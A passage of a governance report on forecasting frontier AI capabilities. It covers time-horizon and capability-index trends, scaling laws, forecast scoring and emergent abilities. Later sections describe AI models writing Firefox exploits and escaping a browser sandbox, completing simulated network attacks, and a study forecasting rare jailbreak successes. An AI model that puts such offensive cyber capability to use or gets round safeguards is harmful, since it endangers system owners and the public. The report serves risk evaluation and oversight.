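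The doubling time in METR's trend is more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. If the horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size moves a forecast date by a little over four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

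When it introduced the measure, METR (2025) noted that a tenfold error in the level would shift an arrival date by only about two years. At today's faster pace, the same error would shift it by about one year. Faster growth makes the date less sensitive to measurement error, but it also brings the date closer.

The same multiple on this scale can be harder for a model to achieve at some points than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a company's record covers the period when its models passed through this easy stretch, the company should not extrapolate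 the slope from that period.

### Too few long tasks

Most tasks in METR's original set took people eight hours or less. The January revision increased the set from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Models soon exceeded the range of the revised set as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

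Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. A work week is about 40 hours, so the November figure is near the top of her range. She extrapolated from the long-run trend and allowed for some acceleration, but progress was faster than she expected.

The November update adds much longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the times humans need to complete them as estimates. Timing several experts for weeks on each task would be slow and expensive. The full title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

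METR also added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. These results matter for thresholds on automated AI research, because a researcher has to choose what to work on as well as write the code. They matter less for thresholds on cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually see at once whether a step has worked.

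*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside the two companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected, because METR's tasks are tidier than office work and METR found that models do worse on messy tasks. But a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so even if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, work inside OpenAI would trail the extrapolation by a year and a half. Naam also finds that the gap is widening. A company whose threshold concerns its own research should therefore measure models' success on its own projects and use METR's series only as a comparison.

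### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI covers more models than METR's series and has narrower uncertainty intervals at the frontier. Epoch AI fits its current trend to the 13 reasoning models that each set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and finds a rise of 14 points a year. Scores for models without reasoning had risen by 6 points a year. The last of the 13, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, that uncertainty equals nearly three months of progress in either direction.

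To get a prediction interval, Epoch AI recalculates all the scores and the trend 500 times on resampled data, then adds the scatter of individual models around the line. For November 12, 2026, the trend predicts a score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. A company could use the same method for its own chart.

Claude Fable 5.2, which arrived that week, was at the very top of the range. It scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. The new score is 6 points above the trend line, or about five months ahead of it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. Hong (2026) tried both models on Epoch AI's real tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the organisation's standard for an employee, so a high score on the index does not mean that a model can replace skilled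 staff.

The slope depends on where the trend starts. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose by about 11 points a year on average. At that rate, the invented company that is 11 points from its threshold would reach it in almost 12 months, compared with 9.4 months at the rate since September 2024.

Ten of the 13 record-setting models came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic, so for companies other than OpenAI, the frontier trend mostly reflects OpenAI's progress. Anthropic's best public score rose from 143.0 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 18.5 points a year. This estimate is rough because it uses only two models, but it shows how a company catching up can improve faster than the frontier. At 18.5 points a year, the invented company would reach its threshold in about seven months.

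### Doubling times for software and cyber tasks

AISI publishes the main outside series for a specific dangerous capability. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates the report to December 18, 2025, and says it draws on two years of tests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomy, safeguards and human influence. AISI has since updated its cyber figures in shorter posts.

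The table compares its estimates with those for general software tasks.

| Tasks | Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR's first estimate | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Software | AISI, from METR's data since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7 times |
| Software | November 2026, as reported by Faisal | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| Cyber | AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
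| Cyber | AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 6 times |

The February estimate for cyber and the 4.2-month figure for software are too close to tell apart, since the cyber estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time. Both figures use 80% reliability, but AISI's token limit slows the measured growth on cyber tasks.

The change between AISI's two cyber estimates matters more to a board. Suppose a company's models have a cyber horizon of five hours and it considers 40 hours dangerous, which is three doublings away. The company would have calculated a lead time of 24 months from AISI's November 2025 estimate, but 14 months from the February 2026 estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both performed well above the February trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

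AISI also tracks how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, lag behind closed ones. On cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about level with the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If a company's model crosses a cyber threshold today, its safeguards may protect the public from that level of capability for only a few months.

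### How a general index can miss a fast-moving domain

GPT-5.5 was well ahead of AISI's cyber trend but close to the trend on the ECI, Epoch AI's general index, so a board that watched only the ECI would have missed the model's lead in cyber. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the ECI trend line stood at 160.1. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 and the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, both well inside the prediction interval.

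Averaging hides differences in how fast abilities improve. Suppose an index gives equal weight to 20 tests, two of which are about hacking. If scores on those two rise by 30 points a year and scores on the other 18 rise by 12, the index rises by (2 × 30 + 18 × 12) / 20, or 13.8 points a year. The invented company would see its usual slope of about 14 and expect an 11-point gap to take more than nine months to close. At the rate for hacking alone, the gap would close in less than four and a half months.

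A general index is still useful because it uses far more data than any single-domain series and can reveal a broad change in pace. But each threshold also needs a series from its own domain, even if that series is short and noisy.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Few public trend series cover biology or chemistry. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tracks both in its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, along with cyberattack and loss of control. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including the leading American and Chinese companies. Over the previous year, the highest value of its Risk Index had risen by 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

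The platform scores safety as well as capability, testing, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests or resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. The GPT and Claude families kept consistently low risk scores even as the companies released stronger models. Combining safety and capability in one index helps in judging a released product, but it makes the index a poor early warning of capability. A company could keep its risk score flat by improving refusals while its models became much more dangerous in the hands of anyone who stole them or removed the safeguards.

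The separate test results are more useful for tracking a trend. In one year, the top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 on a test of cyberattack knowledge and from 25 to 40 on Cybench. Four models beat human experts at finding faults in biological protocols, while scores on a test of knowledge relevant to chemical weapons rose only slightly. Mythos Preview's perfect score made the Cybench figures out of date within months, so a quarterly report can be too slow for a test that models are about to saturate.

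### Released models, revised scales and shared tests

Public series usually lag behind the models companies have internally. The scores behind Epoch AI's September trend include no Mythos model, although Anthropic had published a system card for Mythos Preview in April. METR publishes a time horizon only after a model is public, needs at least one to two weeks for a typical evaluation, and skips some models for lack of staff. In mid-2026 it had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR's November update, which includes GPT-6 Astra, came 15 weeks after OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in that model.

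A company can reduce this delay by scoring its own unreleased models on an outside scale. Epoch AI's method is public and many of the benchmarks are available, so staff could calculate a provisional ECI score within days of finishing a model. METR keeps some of its tasks private, so the company would have to ask METR to run them.

Even the same model's results can change between versions. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which completed the 32-step network attack in six of ten runs, up from three. With so few runs, the difference could be chance, but the newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. A chart that plots each model once, at its release date, would not show such an improvement.

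The publishers of these series also revise their scales. In March 2026 METR corrected an analysis error that had affected its measurements. Epoch AI refits its whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, and Globaia, a site that charts the index, notes that this can shift earlier scores by a few points. Three points on the index equals more than two months of progress. A company should save a dated copy of the outside data with each board paper, then recalculate the old data points on the new scale before telling directors that the pace has changed.

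Agreement between series can be weaker evidence than it looks, because they overlap. Concordia AI and Anthropic, for example, have both used Cybench. METR's software tasks include some cybersecurity, so they partly overlap with AISI's. If developers train heavily on the kind of task that two series have in common, both will rise, even if the models improve less at other work. A director who sees three rising lines should ask how many different sets of tasks they are based on.

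A company's control over access also limits an evaluator's independence. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in AI regulation. AISI therefore relies on companies to let it test unreleased models, and a company that dislikes the results could offer less access next time. Companies can also restrict what is published. Newsroom America describes METR's November study of progress at Anthropic as heavily redacted.

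### Do companies act on outside findings?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies respond to outside evaluations. Its researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports, dated between March 2023 and August 2026, by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks.

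Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate response to 154 of those 179 (86%). A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments took up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but took binding action in only one case.

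The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies in the study's sample ignored a serious finding, because a company may have fixed a problem without saying so or for another reason. Directors can find out what happened at their own company by asking management for a list of every outside finding about its models, what staff did about each one, and who checked that it worked. They could ask for the same list whenever an outside trend shows a shorter lead time than the company's own.

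## Can a model's results be predicted before it is trained?

All the trends described so far are based on test scores from finished models, but a company planning a large training run has to make decisions months before it has a model to test. It can forecast fairly well how accurately the finished model will predict text. Using that forecast to predict the model's score on a particular test is much less reliable, especially if today's models fail almost every task in the test.

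### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts, so a lower loss is better. Loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows:

loss = aC^b + c

C is the compute, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The company estimates a, b and c by training small models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and the result closely matched the prediction. However, OpenAI had trained the smaller models the same way as GPT-4, and models trained with a new method could follow a different curve.

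The second step converts the loss into a test score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the traditional formula, an S-shaped curve:

score = a × σ(b(L − l₀)) + c

L is the loss, often measured on the test's own questions, and l₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve. σ is the same logistic function that Epoch AI uses for its capability scale. The values of a, b and c set the curve's height, steepness and floor, and they differ from test to test.

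The table shows an invented example. The loss L is 1.2 + 0.3C^(−0.15), where C is training compute divided by the compute of the planned run, and the score is 1 / (1 + e^(20(L − 1.5))).

| Compute, relative to the planned run | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 2.05 | 0.002% |
| 1/100 | 1.80 | 0.3% |
| 1/10 | 1.62 | 8% |
| 1 (the planned run) | 1.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.41 | 85% |

The two smallest models would almost certainly solve nothing on a 35-task test. If the company had trained only very small models, it could estimate the loss curve but would have no successes from which to estimate the second curve, which relates loss to score. Even with estimates of both curves, a small error in the forecast loss would become a large error in the predicted score. If the company forecast a loss of 1.55 instead of 1.50, an error of about 3%, it would predict a score of 27% instead of 50%.

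### How often can companies predict a test score?

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and registered its predictions before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. OpenAI noted that very low success rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. This is a serious limitation for safety, because a company most wants to forecast a dangerous capability while its models still lack it.

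Other tests have been less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. The results also depended on the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one group's models showed a clean trend while another group's scores went up and down.

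The 39% figure slightly understates how often results can be predicted. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so they counted a late, steep S-curve as a failure, although newer methods can sometimes extrapolate one.

Another approach is to leave out the loss and predict the score directly from compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that two steps compound the errors of each. Their formula resembles the one OpenAI used for HumanEval:

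−log(score) = A / C^α

If α is such that ten times as much compute halves the left-hand side, a model that scores 25% would score 50% with ten times the compute, 71% with a hundred times and 84% with a thousand times. Across 12 common benchmarks, the formula predicted the scores of larger models with an average error of 2 points. But those models used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the largest ones used to fit the formula. Krajewski and colleagues also left out results less than 5 points above chance, so the method still requires models that have begun to succeed.

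van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get useful results from models that fail. They make each problem easier by showing the model part of a worked solution, or by letting a stronger model influence its choice of words. Small models that score near zero without help begin to succeed, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints grow. The researchers fit one curve to compute and hint level together, then read off the prediction for a large model with no hints.

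One experiment used models with at most a thousandth of the target model's compute to predict its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The target scored 25.9%, and the prediction was within 3 points. A standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across several model families and three tests.

van Adrichem and colleagues mention forecasts of dangerous capabilities as a possible use, but their tests consist of mathematics and expert questions. They expect that the method could extend to long agent tasks, which they have not yet tried. A company that applied it to biological weapons might also need to write out worked solutions that would themselves be dangerous.

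### Learning from other developers' models

Few companies can afford to train a long series of models just to make forecasts. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used 77 existing models from 21 families. A single weighted average of standard test scores, with weights chosen to best capture the differences between models, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three such averages together explained about 97%. The paper interprets the first average as general capability.

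With a single factor, the method consists of two equations:

capability = θ × log(compute) + ν

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × capability + α

Here p is the chance of success on the task being forecast. Each model family has its own θ and ν, because some developers get more capability than others from the same compute. The task has its own β and α, which are the same for every family. A company can therefore estimate β and α from any models tested on the task, including its rivals', and needs only its own models to estimate θ and ν.

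Ruan and colleagues tested the method by leaving out the strongest models. Using only weaker models, they accurately predicted how GPT-4 and Claude 2 would score on AgentBench, a set of agent tasks. In May 2024 they also published predictions for models that did not yet exist. By September they had results from 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up well.

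The AgentBench test used GPT-4's actual scores on other benchmarks. A company does not have such scores for a model it has not yet trained, so it would first have to forecast the model's general capability, and a new training method can change θ and ν. A general factor can also fail to reflect rapid progress in one domain. GPT-5.5, for example, exceeded the cyber trend but stayed close to the general one.

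### A forecast for January 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) used this kind of method to make forecasts with dates. It compared six ways of predicting the best score on a test, each starting from either training compute or release date. Two predicted the score directly. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, either Ruan and colleagues' main factor or an Elo rating, which is based on how often people prefer one model's answers to another's.

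The researchers tested all six methods on 38 existing models, fitting each method to older models and using it to predict the scores of newer ones. The table gives the typical error for frontier models in percentage points.

| General measure of ability | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct forecast) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Main factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

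Release date predicted scores best when combined with a general measure of capability, perhaps because release date reflects better training methods as well as larger computing budgets. Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method, which predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date and then its score from that rating, because Elo ratings were available for almost all frontier models. Some of their back-tests covered only two months, so the researchers had little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

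They made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs: one for models in a simple agent set-up (low elicitation) and one for the best publicly reported agents (high elicitation).

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best agents, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% in February |
| Simple set-up, January 2026 | 54% | 76.8% in February |
| Best agents reach 90% | March 2026 | 93.9% in April 2026 |
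| Simple set-up reaches 90% | January 2028 | 97% by September 2026 |

The first result is from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The second is from Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), which reports a run in which the benchmark's maintainers gave every model the same simple agent. The April score is Mythos Preview's, from the leaderboard page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The September score is Claude Opus 5's in a simple agent, from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

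The forecast for the best agents was 6 points too high in early 2026, and its predicted date for reaching 90% was about right. The forecast for the simple set-up was 23 points too low, and its predicted date was at least 16 months too late. A likely reason for the low forecast is the spread of reasoning models. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their curves almost entirely to models that improved through larger pretraining, and they warned that models trained to reason at length could progress faster. Reasoning models do much of the planning and checking that elaborate agent software used to provide, so they can score well in a simple set-up.

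On Cybench, the hacking test, the central estimate was that the best agents would reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 35 of the 40 challenges and it solved them all, so it would have scored at least 87.5% on the full set. Models reached the 90% level, or came very close to it, about eight months before the central estimate and at the earliest edge of the interval. A company that had timed its cyber safeguards for December would have been months too late.

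SWE-bench Verified lost much of its value as a benchmark during the forecast period. OpenAI audited 138 of the tasks that models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. A model that failed all of the flawed tasks could score at most 84%, but models have since scored 97%, so they must have passed most of them unless someone had repaired the tasks. The models may have memorized solutions, since every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. The forecast of 90% for the best agents may therefore have come true partly because the answers were in the models' training data.

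### Forecasts of dangerous results

A company can also ask people for a forecast. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked professional forecasters when models would first score highly on the company's dangerous-capability evaluations. The median answers ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the capability. Forecasters can allow for a new training method that a fitted curve doesn't account for, but directors can't check a judgement as easily as a formula. Experienced forecasters can also be wrong, as Cotra's estimate for METR's time horizons showed.

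Another kind of forecast covers harmful answers too rare to appear in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the chance that each of up to 1,000 test requests would get a model to give dangerous instructions. It then fitted a line to the ten highest chances, on a logarithmic scale, and extended it to predict the highest chance among as many as 90,000 requests.

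Jones and colleagues' forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, whereas an unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the method tended to overestimate the risk. It requires a finished model to test, so it can inform a decision about whether to release a model but not whether to train one.

To predict how much a model would help an attacker, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression on public benchmark scores:

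uplift = β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

Uplift here is people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. A company could forecast an untrained model's uplift by putting its forecast benchmark scores into the equation, but nobody has fitted the equation yet, and there is little data to fit it to. The paper lists nine experiments, but only five report uplift ratios, giving nine ratios between 0.94 and 2.5. The ratio also varies by task for the same model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.5 when people drafted plans to acquire biological weapons and 1.32 when they worked on reconstructing a virus.

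### How to score a forecast

In its 2023 report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training future large models, and hoped others would do the same. Companies' more recent public warnings have been vaguer. OpenAI's December 2025 warning about cyberattacks and Anthropic's warning to investors about automated research were both right about the direction of change, but neither included a probability, so nobody can score their accuracy.

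To find out how good its forecasts are, a company has to write down the model, the test version, the elicitation, the date and the probability in advance. For example, it might give a 20% chance that the strongest model from its next training run will score at least 75% on version 2 of a test by June 1, using a stated set of tools and at most 50 million tokens per attempt.

Leaving out any of these makes a wrong forecast easier to explain away. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a February 2026 upgrade to its agent software, test environments and token limits that raised scores significantly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in the maintainers' simple agent and 80.9% on the leaderboard page, so a forecast of 80% would have been right or wrong depending on the set-up.

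The *Brier score* is a common measure of accuracy for forecasts like these. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table shows five invented forecasts for one new model.

| Event | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
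|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at least 90% on test B | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Scores at least 60% on test C | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Scores at least 75% on test C (the capability threshold) | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| Completes a simulated attack on a network | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Makes beginners five times as successful in a laboratory | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The average Brier score is 0.19, which is better than always forecasting 50%. But the largest error is in the forecast about the threshold, which the company thought the model would probably not reach. The Brier score penalizes a false alarm as heavily as an equally confident failure to warn, although the failure may be much more dangerous. Directors should therefore see the individual forecasts as well as the average. They also need results from several training runs, because five forecasts about one model can all be wrong for the same reason.

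### Before a board approves a training run

Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training, where appropriate. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) lists what a company could tell governments or the public before training starts. The list includes the dates of the run, the expected compute, a description of the training data, the expected capability level and whether the model will approach a risk threshold. It also covers security, monitoring during training, and who will test the model and for how long. Belfield points out that readers can check some of these items against each other. The list would also suit a board paper. Directors should ask for an explanation if a company plans a much larger run but expects hardly any gain in capability.

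Suppose the invented company, whose threshold is at 171, expects its next model to reach 169 with the best elicitation. If its past forecasts have typically been off by 3 points, the model has about a 25% chance of reaching the threshold. If the company is changing its training method, a typical error of 6 points may be more realistic, and the chance rises to 37%. The board could approve the run on condition that work on safeguards starts straight away. If training takes four months and the safeguards take six, staff would have to start on the safeguards two months before training begins for both to finish together.

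The board could also ask the company to train the model differently. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested that forecasts could let developers avoid building models with certain dangerous capabilities. For example, a company might leave biological sequence data out of the training set if it expected the model to come close to its threshold for biological weapons.

Directors should ask which assumptions the forecast depends on. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should state such assumptions openly. Two examples are that weaker abilities will appear early enough to warn of dangerous ones, and that the forecast accounts for everything that will change between today's models and the next. The paper warns that better algorithms or new techniques applied after pretraining can produce dangerous capabilities without any increase in compute. A forecast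 based on pretraining loss would miss improvements from those later techniques.

A company can limit the damage from a wrong forecast by also predicting intermediate results. Before the run, staff write down the range of scores they expect after a quarter, half and three quarters of the planned compute. If the model scores above the range at the halfway point, they tell the board while it can still pause the run.

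## Do dangerous capabilities arrive smoothly or in jumps?

Predicting scores partway through a training run helps only if the dangerous ability builds up gradually enough for staff to notice. If it appears all at once near the end, halfway results will look reassuring. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how often abilities appear suddenly and how much of the suddenness comes from the way they score the tests.

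### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collects dozens of examples. On two- and three-digit arithmetic, for instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, and then the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. The paper argues that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

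A long run of failures can also mislead experts about the cause. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, later scored above chance without the architectural change they had proposed.

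Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. If the right answer to a sum is 5,792 and a model writes 5,791, an all-or-nothing test gives it zero, the same as a model that writes nonsense. According to Quanta Magazine, when the three researchers rescored addition problems by how much of the digit sequence each model got right, scores rose gradually with model size.

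### A task with ten steps

As in the earlier example of a five-stage attack, the chances at each step multiply. With ten independent steps and a chance of success p at each:

chance of completing the attack = p^10

| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising the success rate at each step from 60% to 70% adds about 2 percentage points to the whole-attack score, which a 35-task test would almost certainly miss. An increase from 80% to 95% at each step raises the whole-attack score from 11% to 60%.

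Tracking the steps can make a large difference to a forecast. Suppose success at each step of a ten-step attack was 75% three months ago, is 80% now, and keeps rising by 5 points a quarter. The company's threshold is a 50% chance of completing the attack. Whole-attack scores have risen from 5.6% to 10.7%, and a straight line through them reaches 50% in 23 months. But the whole-attack score will reach 50% when success at each step reaches 93.3%, which will take only eight months at the current rate.

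Forecasters can therefore use Schaeffer and colleagues' argument if they record smoother measures, such as step scores, before a jump occurs. A company that kept only pass-or-fail results can't recover the step scores afterward unless it still has the transcripts or can rerun the old models. The smooth measure also has to predict the task score. Wei and colleagues looked at six of their emergent tasks and found that the models' loss improved even while their scores stayed close to chance, but they couldn't tell from this how large a model would have to be before the scores rose.

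The whole-attack score still matters, because an attacker who completes nine steps out of ten may gain nothing. The rise from 11% to 60% is a real increase in the danger to victims, even if the progress behind it is smooth.

Step scores gave some warning on AISI's 32-step network attack. *How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 blog post, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28 steps in the best of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview's first full completion was therefore a smaller advance than the pass-or-fail record implied.

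Average step scores give much less warning when one step is far harder than the rest. Suppose a model attempting a ten-step attack succeeds at nine steps 95% of the time and at the tenth only 1% of the time. Its average step score is 85.6%, but it completes the whole attack 0.6% of the time. If the next model raises the hard step to 90%, the average rises by 9 points, to 94.5%, while success at the whole attack rises to 57%. A company should therefore plot the hardest step separately, though a score that has stayed near zero is hard to extrapolate.

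Some jumps remain when researchers use smoother measures. Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the argument about scoring and objected that abilities also emerge on classification tasks, where a model picks an answer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some genuine discontinuities could exist.

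### Firefox: two exploits, then 181

In early 2026 Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for security flaws in the Firefox browser. It then tested whether the model could turn the flaws it had found into exploits, or working attacks. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total.

Anthropic repeated the test with Mythos Preview, which it announced in April, two months after Opus 4.6. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 181 working exploits and 29 attempts that gained partial control. If these come from the 250 attempts described in the system card, the success rate was about 72%. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to write exploits, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

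Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two bugs, so the total overstates the model's range. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which confines malicious code, and other defences, so a success did not show that the model could break into an ordinary copy of Firefox.

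Anthropic already had a test with partial credit, but it did not show the jump coming. The test grades the crashes that a model can cause in open-source software from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of the program's flow. From about 7,000 starting points, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest tiers, one at tier 3 and none above that. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest tiers, a little more than twice as many, plus a handful at tiers 3 and 4 and ten at tier 5. Anyone extrapolating from the lower tiers would have expected more crashes but would have had no basis for predicting the ten at tier 5.

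*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern on ExploitBench, which scores 16 separate abilities involved in exploiting a browser engine. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress in building attack tools inside the engine's sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. When every model used the same software, Mythos Preview went on to run code of its choice for 21 of the 41 flaws, while the other models were stopped by the sandbox and did so for none.

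Mythos Preview looks much closer to trend on another measure. Anthropic counts how much simulated money its models can steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues report that the total doubled every 1.1 months for models before Claude Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months since, and they treat Mythos Preview as a continuation of the faster trend. But the test has only 12 contracts, and a few valuable ones can dominate the total.

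### How far from the trend?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a specialised version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

*How good is Mythos?* reached a very different answer a few weeks earlier. Its pooled estimate placed Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead on cyber tests, and 2.6 months at the optimistic end of the range. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the data. The blog post relied partly on results from an early version of the model, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Its strongest evidence against a jump was CyberGym, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects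 that CyberGym is essentially saturated, in which case it could not have shown a large lead.

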